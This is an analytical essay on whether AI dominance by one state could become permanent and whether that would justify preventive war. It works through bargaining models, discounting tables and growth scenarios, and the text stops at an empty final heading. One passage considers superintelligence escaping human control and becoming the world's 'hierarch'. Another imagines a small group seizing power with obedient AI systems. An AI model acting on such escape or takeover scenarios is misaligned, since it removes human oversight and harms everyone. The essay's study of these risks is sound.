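# Would AI dominance be permanent, and would that justify striking early to prevent it?

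## Preventive war and the meaning of permanent dominance

A preventive war is a war that a state begins in order to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Several writers on security now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could give states a new reason to start one. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to rivals. Suppose state A expects state B's AI to make B impossible to challenge within two years. Until then, A can still interfere through sabotage, cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres, but afterwards it cannot. Should A act now, and does it matter whether B's dominance would last ten years or for ever?

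Intuitively, it matters a good deal whether dominance is permanent. A can hope to outlast ten years of subjection, rebuilding and finding allies in the meantime. Permanent subjection would remove that hope, and might make even a very destructive war look worth fighting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) allows that growth driven by AI might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, but one side could still be permanently subject to the other even if everyone grew richer.

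### Why a rising rival can provoke war

A pre-emptive war forestalls an attack that the striker believes is imminent, whereas a preventive war is fought when no attack is on its way. Scott Silverstone, speaking in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, called preventive war "simply about fear of the future", and put the arguments for using force against Iraq, Iran's nuclear programme and North Korea in that category. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state builds very advanced AI, but much of the danger it describes is preventive war,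 in which a state fights because its position is about to get worse.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as prevention. Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power, while others include a threatened loss of status or prestige. Under Levy's definition, B's growing wealth or scientific progress gives A a preventive motive only to the extent that A expects B to turn it into military strength. Mueller broadens the definition in a different way, using "preventive attack" to cover cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as open war. His term fits the AI case, because many of the things A might do to B's data centres or researchers would fall short of war.

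War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer. The usual explanation for why a shift in power can still lead to war is the commitment problem: a rising state cannot bind itself now not to use its greater power later.

If states A and B dispute a province, each might win a war half the time today, while in two years B would win nine times out of ten. This change in the odds is a power shift. An even split of the province suits both states today, but in two years B can demand about nine tenths of it, and A will have to give way because fighting would get it no more. B would gladly promise today to keep to the even split, since war would hurt B too. But no court or police force can hold B to the promise, and B will have good reason to break it. A may therefore choose to fight now at even odds rather than accept about a tenth of the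 province later, even though both states would be better off if B's promise could be enforced.

Neither state in this argument is confused or malicious. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which gave the argument its standard form, assumes that the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell found the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, in several kinds of conflict. One kind is bargaining over things that affect future power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A bargain over AI chips would be of this kind, because whatever A conceded this year would help B demand more the next.

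Most declining states do not start wars. According to Military Strategy Magazine, they have usually responded to a rising power by counter-balancing, for instance by buying more weapons or conscripting more soldiers. That takes time, and A believes it has two years. It faces a closing window, a limited period in which action can still succeed. Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the strength of the preventive motive depends on, among other things, how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up and how likely it thinks a later war is. How long the state expects to stay behind also matters, and claims about AI have made that question urgent.

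### What AI is supposed to change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of it. Some researchers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improved version does that research better.

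*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument that a lead in AI can become world dominance, which it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does most of the work of AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest grows at an accelerating pace until nobody can catch up. The leader applies its AI to weapons, missile defences, cyberwarfare and industrial production until it could disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. It can then stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and so make its position permanent. Permanence therefore depends on a political act as well as a self-reinforcing technological gap, because the leader has to decide to suppress its rivals and then succeed.

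Scholars disagree about how much anyone can say about superintelligence. James Fearon, writing again on the subject thirty years later in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition. He complains that sensible discussion of policy is impossible if people may credit AI with any power that the laws of physics allow. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Both points seem right, and together they suggest caution about claims of permanence, since anyone who cannot say what superintelligence could do in its first year is poorly placed to say what it could prevent forever.

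The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual name for the position that B might reach, a decisive strategic advantage. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an actor has this when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). This definition does not mention keeping that domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter one, under which the actor can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and also "sustain that position indefinitely".

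Because the two definitions share a name, a reader can switch between them and assume permanence without an argument for it. Evidence that B could defeat everyone in 2030 would establish an advantage in Bostrom's sense, but would not show whether B could still do so in 2060. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the concept, adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It suggests that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. Bostrom's definition is safer to reason with because it does not assume that the advantage will last.

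### From a temporary lead to permanent dominance

B may lead A in AI for a time, but A may still be able to catch up. Much public talk of AI dominance refers only to this kind of lead. President Trump's Executive Order 14179 pledges to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of such policies, argues that they rest on an assumption that temporary advantages in speed become permanent strategic positions.

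B's lead may also keep widening. Forethought points out that if two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger one pulls away. A fixed head start in AI can have a similar effect. Suppose B's AI is always one year ahead of A's. While AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, B has twice what A has. If an intelligence explosion shortens the doubling time to a month, the same one-year lead gives B about four thousand times as much. This helps explain why Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays Amadori and colleagues quote among the sources of the dominance doctrine, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. But if progress later levels off, A reaches the same plateau a year after B and the gap disappears. Whether B stays dominant then depends on whether it can use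 its temporary superiority to stop A from reaching that plateau.

B is dominant if it can impose its terms on all its rivals, whether or not it chooses to. Even with an enormous lead, B is not dominant if any rival can refuse those terms. A modest lead might be enough if it is in the one capability that matters, such as finding an enemy's submarines.

Dominance is permanent if rivals have no realistic chance of ending it later by catching up or joining forces, or of outlasting it. It need not last forever to count as permanent for a state deciding whether to strike, as long as that state cannot reasonably expect it to end by any particular date.

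### What exactly would last

If B achieves dominance that lasts in some way, A still needs to know whether the lasting thing is B's rank among states or a regime. B could remain first in the world for centuries while its governments, laws and aims change many times. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a different possibility, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage. In that case, one type of government, shared by several countries, keeps the upper hand. Other writers whom Amadori and colleagues cite fear that AI surveillance could sustain an unshakable totalitarian regime. B's rank could also outlast its regime, since Amadori and colleagues doubt that a state that won an AI race could be sure of its internal stability. If B's ruling party fell while B stayed on top, A might lose the enemy it feared without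 gaining any power.

A set of values could outlive both the state and the regime if each generation of rulers, or the AI systems that serve them, passed it on unchanged. People who write about the far future call this lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs is fixed so firmly that it persists indefinitely. Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader and fits any of these cases. It means a world order with a single highest decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own supremacy, whoever or whatever that agency is.

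The dominant power might not be human. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy, but that if superintelligence escapes human control, "it might itself become the hierarch". Control by an AI system changes A's problem more than any other variant, because B would lose along with everyone else and A would gain nothing by developing superintelligence first. If A fears the AI itself rather than B's rank, it has a reason to stop both programmes, including its own, instead of trying to overtake B, and it may share that interest with B.

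### Catching up and combining

One way rivals can undo a lead is by catching up, usually through diffusion, the spread of a technology by copying, trade, theft or independent rediscovery. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had developed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if well-resourced states can steal the files that hold a trained model, they may always be able to catch up that way, provided they have the skill to use and improve what they take. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies go first and then put the results to better use. A state with that plan has little reason to attack, since an attack would destroy the research it hopes to copy.

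Weaker states can also rebalance by combining against the leader, even if each remains behind it. Forethought gives the example of the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. Even if larger economies grew faster, the United States could not outgrow the rest of the world on its own, because the other three quarters could trade among themselves and form a larger economy. This stops working once the leader, alone or with its partners, produces more than half of world output, as the United States and its allies together already do.

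B therefore has two problems, and solving one may aggravate the other. To prevent catching up, B must guard its secrets and refuse to sell its best technology, but this gives the excluded countries a reason to unite against it. To prevent rebalancing, B must keep them from uniting, and one of the obvious ways to do that is generous trade, which makes its technology easier to imitate.

### Two test cases

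Suppose B produces 99% of the world's output, which Forethought treats as a possible route to a decisive strategic advantage without any aggression. If A is small and poor but has nuclear weapons that B can neither find nor destroy, B still cannot safely invade it. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States, 2% of China's, and a tiny economy compared with either, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, even a state with far better technology has trouble forcing its political will on weaker adversaries.

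So B can have an overwhelming, perhaps permanent, lead and still lack dominance as long as A's weapons stay secure. But A's threat of nuclear retaliation is believable only over interests that A regards as vital. On lesser matters, such as the terms of trade or the division of resources in space, B may get its way every time. A could keep its independence for centuries yet have almost no say in what happens outside its borders. It is much harder to judge whether preventing that outcome would justify a war than whether preventing conquest would.

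In the reverse case, B could subjugate every other state but never does. B is still dominant, because dominance describes what B can do, and its dominance is permanent if nobody could ever take that ability away. The United States came somewhere near this position when it alone had nuclear weapons. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, ethical, political and normative constraints kept it from using the monopoly to conquer the world. This precedent is only mildly reassuring, since the monopoly lasted four years and the early arsenal was small.

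A must judge in advance whether B will show restraint, and Patell and Guest give two reasons this is difficult. A promise that binds B today may not hold once the gains from breaking it are enormous, and B's intentions may change, because leaders are replaced and great power may alter the people who hold it. The second problem grows with time. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 2% chance that B acquires a government willing to subjugate the others. The chance of this happening at least once is about 18% over ten years and about 87% over a hundred. Restraint that A could reasonably trust for a decade is therefore much less reassuring if B's power has no end. The same reasoning can also favour peace. Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects B's advantage to be temporary needs to trust B's restraint only until the situation changes.

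### What permanence requires

The claim that AI dominance would be permanent depends on three other claims, and if any of them is false, dominance can end.

For B's dominance to be permanent, its rivals must never close the gap, whether by copying, stealing or rediscovering what B has, or by combining. One leak in fifty years is enough to end the monopoly, unless B has moved so far ahead in the meantime that fifty-year-old technology is of no use to anyone.

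Rivals must lose the power to resist, and the case of the 99% economy shows that even the widest gap does not guarantee this. B must be able to overcome or neutralise the weapons that still let weaker states inflict unbearable damage on a conqueror, and it must stop those states from finding new ones.

The dominant order must also not decay. Even without a capable rival, B could break up, suffer a coup, lose interest in ruling or lose control of its own AI. Forethought describes a version of this danger for alliances. If 51 of 100 equal partners can break away and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A single government could forbid its provinces to secede, and an alliance might hold together through a shared ideology or by using AI to make promises binding. In either case, the safeguards would have to keep working after their designers died.

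## How the duration of dominance changes the reward for acting early

In the dispute over the province, A might fight now rather than accept worse terms later. In Fearon's simple model, that choice depends largely on how much weight A gives to the years after the power shift.

### The condition for a preventive war

In the model, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. The prize might be territory or the right to set the terms of trade. A values a prize received one period from now at d times its worth today, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The stream of prizes is therefore worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

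If A fights today, it wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The war costs A a one-off amount c, win or lose. Fighting is therefore worth

p/(1 − d) − c.

If A waits, its chance of victory drops by s in the next period and never recovers. B will then offer A only just enough to keep it from fighting, so A's position from the next period onwards is worth (p − s)/(1 − d) − c. In the meantime B can try to buy peace by giving A the whole of today's prize, but it has nothing more to give. Waiting is therefore worth at most

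1 + d[(p − s)/(1 − d) − c].

A fights if the first expression is larger than the second. Collecting the terms turns this into

ds/(1 − d) > (1 − p) + (1 − d)c.

The left side is what A loses in all later periods because its odds have worsened. The right side is what A gains by waiting one period. This gain is the most B can add today to the share A would expect from fighting, plus what A saves by delaying the cost of war. Fearon writes the condition with B's chances of victory, P₁ now and P₂ later, as dP₂ − P₁ > c(1 − d)². Substituting P₁ = 1 − p and P₂ = 1 − p + s and dividing by 1 − d gives the same result. Liu and Wen (2021) derive an equivalent threshold for trade wars in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*

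Suppose A has an even chance of winning today (p = 0.5) and would lose two periods' worth of the prize by fighting (c = 2). At d = 0.95, A fights if its chance of victory is about to fall by more than about 0.03. At d = 0.9, the fall has to exceed about 0.08. At d = 0.8, A is too impatient to fight however far its chance is about to fall, because war today is worth only 0.5 to A and B can give it 1 in the first period alone. The formula gives a threshold of 0.225 for this case, but it doesn't apply because it would have A receiving less than nothing in later periods.

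If B is about to become completely dominant, A can expect nothing after the first period, and the condition simplifies to p/(1 − d) > 1 + c. With the same numbers, A fights if d is above about 0.83. Multiplying every payoff, including the cost of war, by the same amount changes neither condition, so a richer world does not by itself make war more attractive.

Fearon stresses that A attacks here because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. This fits the AI case, where A may expect B to make demands without attacking.

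In the model, both the shift in power and the result of the war are permanent. Whoever wins the war keeps the prize in all later periods. A would have less reason to fight if victory gave it only a few good years.

Patience matters less in Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction f of the prize in every later period, and A makes the offers and so keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. Even a perfectly patient A then fights only if s(1 − f) > f, where s is the fall in A's chance of victory. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize, s has to be more than 0.25. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough, since s would have to exceed 1. This result depends on both of Powell's changes. If B made the offers, B would keep everything saved by avoiding war, so a sufficiently patient A would fight over any lasting fall in its chances. Still, anyone who expects a war to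 do lasting damage should hesitate to justify it by the permanence of B's dominance, because the damage would last just as long.

States that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later if a bargain is broken, but permanent dominance also weakens that threat. Fearon compares two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't protect them, because the one who trusts wrongly will be dead. If B permanently dominated A, A would survive but be little more able to retaliate, and B would know this when deciding whether to keep its word.

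### What a yearly loss adds up to

To isolate duration, suppose that B's dominance costs A an amount L every year for as long as it lasts. A's discount rate r is the yearly rate at which it gives less weight to later losses. (A discount factor of 0.95 per year corresponds to a rate of about 5%.) The hazard rate h is the yearly chance that B's dominance ends. After t years, a loss counts for e^(−rt) of its face value, and the chance that A is still suffering it is e^(−ht). Adding up all the years gives a present value of

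L/(r + h).

The two rates enter the sum in the same way, so a patient state that expects dominance to end eventually can have the same stake as a less patient state that expects it to last forever. Dominance is permanent if h is zero. Setting L at 10 gives the following totals.

| How long B's dominance lasts | Loss to A at r = 3% | Loss to A at r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 years | 86 | 100 |
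| Exactly 100 years | 317 | 952 |
| 100 years on average (h = 1%) | 250 | 909 |
| For ever (h = 0) | 333 | 10,000 |

For the state that discounts the future at 3% a year, a century of subjection is already 95% as bad as endless subjection. Removing the 1% yearly chance of release raises its stake by a third, from 250 to 333. For the state that discounts at 0.1%, the same change multiplies the stake by eleven. Whether AI dominance would last for centuries or forever therefore matters little to the first state but is nearly the whole question for the second, though both should care whether it would last ten years or a hundred.

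A state may have less reason to give weight to the distant future than it thinks. A loss in the year 2300 matters only if someone is alive to suffer it, so any yearly risk of a catastrophe that would end both states should be added to r and h. If A estimates that risk at 1% a year, its stake in avoiding permanent dominance is 909 at r = 0.1%, even if no rival could ever overthrow B. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites work by Growiec and Prettner which finds that people become more impatient as existential risk rises. People who consider advanced AI very dangerous should therefore give less weight to the permanence of a rival's dominance, unless they think the danger will soon pass.

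### How far ahead leaders look

At a discount rate of 3%, a loss counts half as much for every 23 years it lies in the future. At 0.1%, halving takes nearly 700 years, so a state with that rate would care about its citizens in the year 2700 about half as much as about those alive now. Few governments, if any, plan like that. But political leaders do not simply apply a discount rate, and the evidence on their time horizons is mixed.

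Levy, in *Preventive War*, expects permanent shifts in power to provoke preventive action more often than temporary ones. He also gives reasons leaders might neglect the distant future. Leaders who start a war face the political consequences themselves but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. Elections may make leaders even more short-sighted, and democratic leaders are more likely than autocrats to lose office after losing a war. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it "most uncharacteristic of politicians" to gamble now for a speculative long-term gain.

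Levy points out, however, that people tend to accept greater risks when they face losses than when they face gains. They also discount future losses less than future gains. A leader who sees B's rise as a loss of A's position may therefore look further ahead than one planning a new railway. Levy draws the finding about discounting from *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, where Streich and Levy (2007) observe that political scientists have mostly borrowed the standard discounting model from economics, although people's actual choices depart from it in several ways.

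Impatience also doesn't always favour peace. *The Politics of Diversion* finds that leaders with short time horizons behave more aggressively abroad, but only if they risk losing office by unconstitutional means. A ruler who fears a coup next year may want a war for reasons unrelated to B's position in 2100.

A more basic objection is that the formula treats permanent subjection as a long series of yearly losses, but a government might regard the end of its country's independence as a single loss, complete on the day it happens. Such a government could be very impatient and still care about permanence. It would add a fixed amount to the stake, and an observer could not work out that amount from any discount rate. Permanence may be more likely to influence leaders this way, since they would not have to care about losses centuries away.

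### Delay and final prevention

So far the comparison has been between suffering B's dominance and avoiding it altogether, but many of the things A might do would only delay it. If A bombs a data centre, B can replace the chips, and if A kills researchers, their published work remains. Whether any attack on an AI programme could do more than delay B's dominance is a separate question, but preventing that dominance would be worth much more than delaying it.

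If a strike postpones permanent dominance by five years, A avoids five yearly losses of 10 and then suffers the rest as before. It gains at most 50, or about 46 at a discount rate of 3%. The gain would be no greater if B's dominance lasted a million years. A five-year delay alone therefore cannot make up for a war in which A loses 100, however patient A is.

If the same war had a chance of permanently preventing B's dominance, A would multiply that chance by the whole stake. At r = 3%, the stake is 333, so A can expect to gain from the war if the chance of success is above 30%. At r = 0.1%, the stake is 10,000, and a chance above 1% is enough.

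Levy applies this point to strikes on weapons programmes. If the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) also models preventive war as effective for only a limited number of periods. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the winner settles the dispute for ever. A government that uses Fearon's logic to defend a strike that B could repair by 2030 is therefore assuming a permanent benefit that the strike would not provide.

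Ways of delaying B that do A little harm look better. If a cyberattack harms A by 5, including the risk of retaliation, and sets B back by a year, A gains nearly 10 from it. This calculation doesn't depend on permanence either, because the result would be much the same if A expected B's dominance to last from 2030 until 2100 and the attack only moved the starting date.

Delay becomes more valuable if it can change the outcome. A might use the five years to overtake B or find allies, or the two states might reach an agreement that they could not have reached in a hurry. At r = 3%, A loses 100 by fighting and recovers about 46 from the delay itself, so the war is worthwhile only if the delay also gives A about a 19% chance of avoiding B's dominance altogether. At r = 0.1%, a chance of about 0.5% is enough. A patient state can therefore convince itself that nearly any delaying action is worthwhile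 by assuming a small chance that the delay will prevent B's dominance.

The same thresholds affect what reassurance can achieve. Patell and Guest argue that credible American promises of restraint could keep rivals from becoming worried enough to start a preventive conflict, provided the rivals are still uncertain what the United States would do. Suppose A could be certain of preventing B's dominance but would lose 100 by doing so. If A discounts at 3%, B has to convince it that the chance of permanent subjection is below 30%. If A discounts at 0.1%, B has to convince it that the chance is below 1%, and it is hard to imagine a promise, inspection or treaty that could do so.

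### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

The 1% threshold should arouse suspicion. If A's discount rate were 0.01%, the stake would be 100,000, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would be enough to justify war. As r and h approach zero, the stake grows without limit, and any chance of success would justify any war with finite losses. Philosophers call this reasoning fanatical, though some accept it because the rules that avoid it also have strange consequences. A government considering war has more practical reasons for doubt.

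Nobody can estimate such small chances accurately enough to make this decision. Advisers who put the chance of success at 2% could hardly rule out 0.5%, which would change the decision from war to peace. At r = 3%, the threshold is 30%, so the true chance could be ten times their estimate, or 20%, without changing the decision.

If A is patient, the stake also comes mostly from the part of the forecast A knows least about, the chance that B's dominance would be permanent. Suppose A puts that chance at 20% and thinks there is an 80% chance that the hazard rate h would be 1%. At r = 0.1%, A's expected loss is about 2,700, of which the permanent case contributes 2,000. At r = 3%, the expected loss is 267, of which the permanent case contributes 67. A patient state's decision therefore depends more than an impatient state's on whether h is exactly zero or merely small. The record of past empires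 can't settle that question, because it covers only a finite period.

Finally, the war might do permanent harm. It might become a nuclear war from which A never recovers, or leave both sides so weak that a third state dominates them. If there is a 1% chance that the war leaves A worse off by 10 a year forever, that chance adds 100 to a patient A's expected loss from the war, doubling it. At r = 3%, it adds only about 3. A patient government that counts a 1% chance of escaping permanent subjection must also count a 1% chance of permanent ruin. The two may cancel out, leaving it without a clear reason to fight.

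### The value of waiting

The case for acting early also leaves out what A could learn by waiting. Two 1974 articles on environmental economics, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, explained why it is often better to delay an irreversible choice. In the standard example, the owner of a piece of wild land can develop it now or wait. The owner could not undo the development, so only waiting leaves the choice between developing and preserving the land open.

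Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in two periods. An owner who develops land at once can expect the average future benefit of developed land, and must keep it developed even if that turns out to be the worse use. An owner who waits will learn which use is better and can then choose it. On average, choosing after learning this is at least as good as committing in advance to the use with the higher average benefit. The difference is the option value of waiting, which exists even if the owner doesn't mind risk. Fisher shows that it is mathematically the same as the value of postponing an investment in a factory.

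Waiting has this value only if A can expect to learn something that could change the decision. The OECD lists the chance to gather new information as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

War is irreversible, so this reasoning applies to A. But A's position is worse than the landowner's, since its chance of success may shrink while it waits. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that B's lead will become permanent dominance, and that otherwise it will fade and do A no harm. A will know which in two years. Striking costs 100 and works half the time if A strikes now, or 40% of the time if it strikes in two years. (Discounting over the two years themselves makes little difference, and the figures leave it out.)

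At r = 0.1%, the stake is 10,000, and striking now is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10,000 − 100 = 900. If A waits, it strikes only if the danger proves real, so waiting is worth 0.2 × (0.4 × 10,000 − 100) = 780, and the patient state strikes now. At r = 3%, the stake is 333. Striking now is then worth −67 and waiting is worth +7, so the less patient state waits.

Both states gain 80 by waiting, because they have an 80% chance of avoiding a pointless war, which would be a loss of 100. Waiting also lowers each state's chance of success by ten percentage points in the case where success matters. That reduction is a loss of 200 for the patient state and about 7 for the other. If the patient state's chance of success in two years were above 46% instead of 40%, it would wait too. So even for a state that cares intensely about permanence, the decision depends on how fast its chance of success is falling, and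 A may be able to preserve that chance by protecting its own missiles, spies and access to B's networks.

The 3% state's decision to wait depends on the assumption that a fading lead does no harm. If B's dominance would instead have a hazard rate of 1% in the less bad case, the 3% state would lose 250 in that case, and striking now would be worth +33 against +7 for waiting. It would strike at once, because by waiting it would learn only whether its loss would be 333 or 250. If the temporary dominance would last for a fixed time, the 3% state waits when that time is less than about 27 years and strikes when it is longer. An impatient government therefore needs to find out whether B would dominate it for a few years or for a generation, and has little use for knowing whether a long dominance would also be permanent.

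If A waits two years to learn how powerful B will become, it could find out too late to act. Rendall and colleagues think that a state would be especially ready to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. That would be strong evidence about B's future power, but A might get it with only weeks left to act.

While it waits, A can also limit B's growth by measures short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does this to a rising rival. In the model, containment gives the rival less reason to fake cooperation, so the declining state can learn more from the rival's behaviour. Export controls on chips might serve this purpose, though they could also convince B that it has nothing to gain by cooperating.

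Tan is more pessimistic about waiting, using a model in which two players decide when to deploy AGI. The player who comes second gets almost nothing, and deployment may cause a catastrophe that harms both equally, whoever is responsible. Waiting therefore gives a player no protection from the catastrophe, and the size of the danger does not affect when they choose to deploy. Tan's players are racing each other rather than choosing whether to strike, but the result depends on the strong assumption that dominance leaves the loser with so little. Tan finds that if the winner has to share enough of the prize, the pressure to deploy too early disappears. Similarly, an A that expected to keep a tolerable share under B's dominance would have more reason to wait.

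### When the leader's window closes

If B's lead will be temporary, A has less reason to strike because it can expect to recover. B then has more reason to strike, because it is now the one whose power is about to decline. Under strict power politics, as Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) describes it, a dominant state in this position should attack the rising challenger while it still can.

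The condition for preventive war also applies to B, with the roles exchanged. Suppose that B would win a war today with probability 0.9, and keep d at 0.95 and c at 2. B then has a reason to fight if its chance of victory is about to fall by more than roughly 0.01, compared with 0.03 for a state that starts with even odds. The threshold is lower because A has little left to offer. B already expects to win nine tenths of the prize by fighting, and getting the remaining tenth from A this year would hardly make up for years of worse terms.

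B might also start a war to avoid the expense of guarding its lead. Powell describes how a state can be led to war by comparing the cost of deterring a rival forever with the cost of trying to remove the threat. If B had to spend 4 a year on watching and deterring A, the present value of that spending would be 133 at r = 3%. A war that cost 100 and was certain to end the need for deterrence would be less expensive, and the saving would be larger if B were more patient.

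Dominant states have often let such windows close. Schweller found that declining authoritarian leaders tended to choose preventive war, whereas democracies had never started one and preferred accommodation, alliances or rearmament. Levy thinks the claim about democracies is too strong but finds it plausible that they are more constrained. But the leading AI states may have options short of war, such as sabotage, that voters would not have to approve or even know about.

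Doubt about permanence can therefore push both sides towards conflict. A may act because it fears that B's lead will last, while B may act because it fears losing that lead. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength, if it can do so reliably. While B is pulling ahead, it would have to limit its AI programme. Once A begins to catch up, A would have to accept limits too, even though it would still be the weaker state.

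## Would an AI lead keep widening or be caught up?

Whether time favours A or B depends on what happens to B's lead once AI begins to change how fast economies grow.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and if they all keep growing at that rate, the ratios between their outputs stay the same. Tom Davidson, in a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, expects AGI to change this by letting a country manufacture labour. At present a rich country can build more factories in a year but not more workers. If AI and robots did the work, a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect such a large acceleration.

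It illustrates the effect with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate is always k times its current size, so bigger economies grow faster. With k = 0.01, the economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and the economy of size 1 at 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
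|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

In year 50 the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so it must stop being accurate some time before then.

In the table, the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, exactly 50 years behind, reaching size 2 in year 50 and size 10 in year 90. The widening ratio makes the larger economy's lead look permanent, but the ratio widens only because the path gets steeper. B's lead in output could therefore become enormous while its lead in time stayed the same, and the lead in time determines how long A would take to catch up once growth levelled off.

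### Trade, supply chains and copying

In this example each country grows alone. Once countries trade, B or its bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, but AI might take even a single country past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is impossible, but raising the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3 gives roughly that figure.)

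Even then, no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more chips. Forethought replies that a break would hurt the other side too. If everyone's output fell to a third, the larger side would still be larger and could go on to outgrow the rest. The larger side could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to get trade terms that preserved its advantage. This reply works only if both sides suffer about equally. If American output fell to a fifth, from 70 to 14, while everyone else's fell by half, from 30 to 15, the United States would no longer be the larger side.

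Forethought is least sure how to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, was enough by itself to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers who pay to use a model can train their own models on its outputs. They can also take apart any chip or robot they buy.

The leader might even help its rivals through ordinary trade. AI supplies thinking, but production also needs workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems' advice to, say, German factories, which would build the first advanced robots in Germany. If those robots built more robots, the next generation would be in Germany too. The US government could ban these sales, but American companies would lose revenue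 and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. In one scenario it considers, the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind. In another, a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

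The risk of later breakaways might not deter a bloc from trying. Forethought notes that people stage coups even though a successful coup sets a precedent for overthrowing its leaders.

### Claims in space

A country might also make a temporary lead last by using it to seize resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could use all the Sun's energy might raise its output about a billionfold. Suppose B briefly produces 90% of world output. If everyone later reaches the limits of technology, A catches up and B's lead ends, unless B has already claimed most of the solar system's energy and raw materials. In that case, A may match B's technology but have few resources to use it on.

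How much of the solar system B could claim is uncertain. If countries got resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system, so its advantage would last longer without growing. To take nearly everything, it would need some benefit from arriving first, and Forethought leaves open whether there is one.

B would also have to defend these claims. Once A had equally good technology, it could dispute them, so B would need to occupy the resources thoroughly enough to hold them. If the other countries kept even a tenth of the solar system's energy, they would have at least 100 million times as much as now reaches Earth. They would be much poorer than B but might still be able to resist it.

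### A model of self-reinforcing advantage

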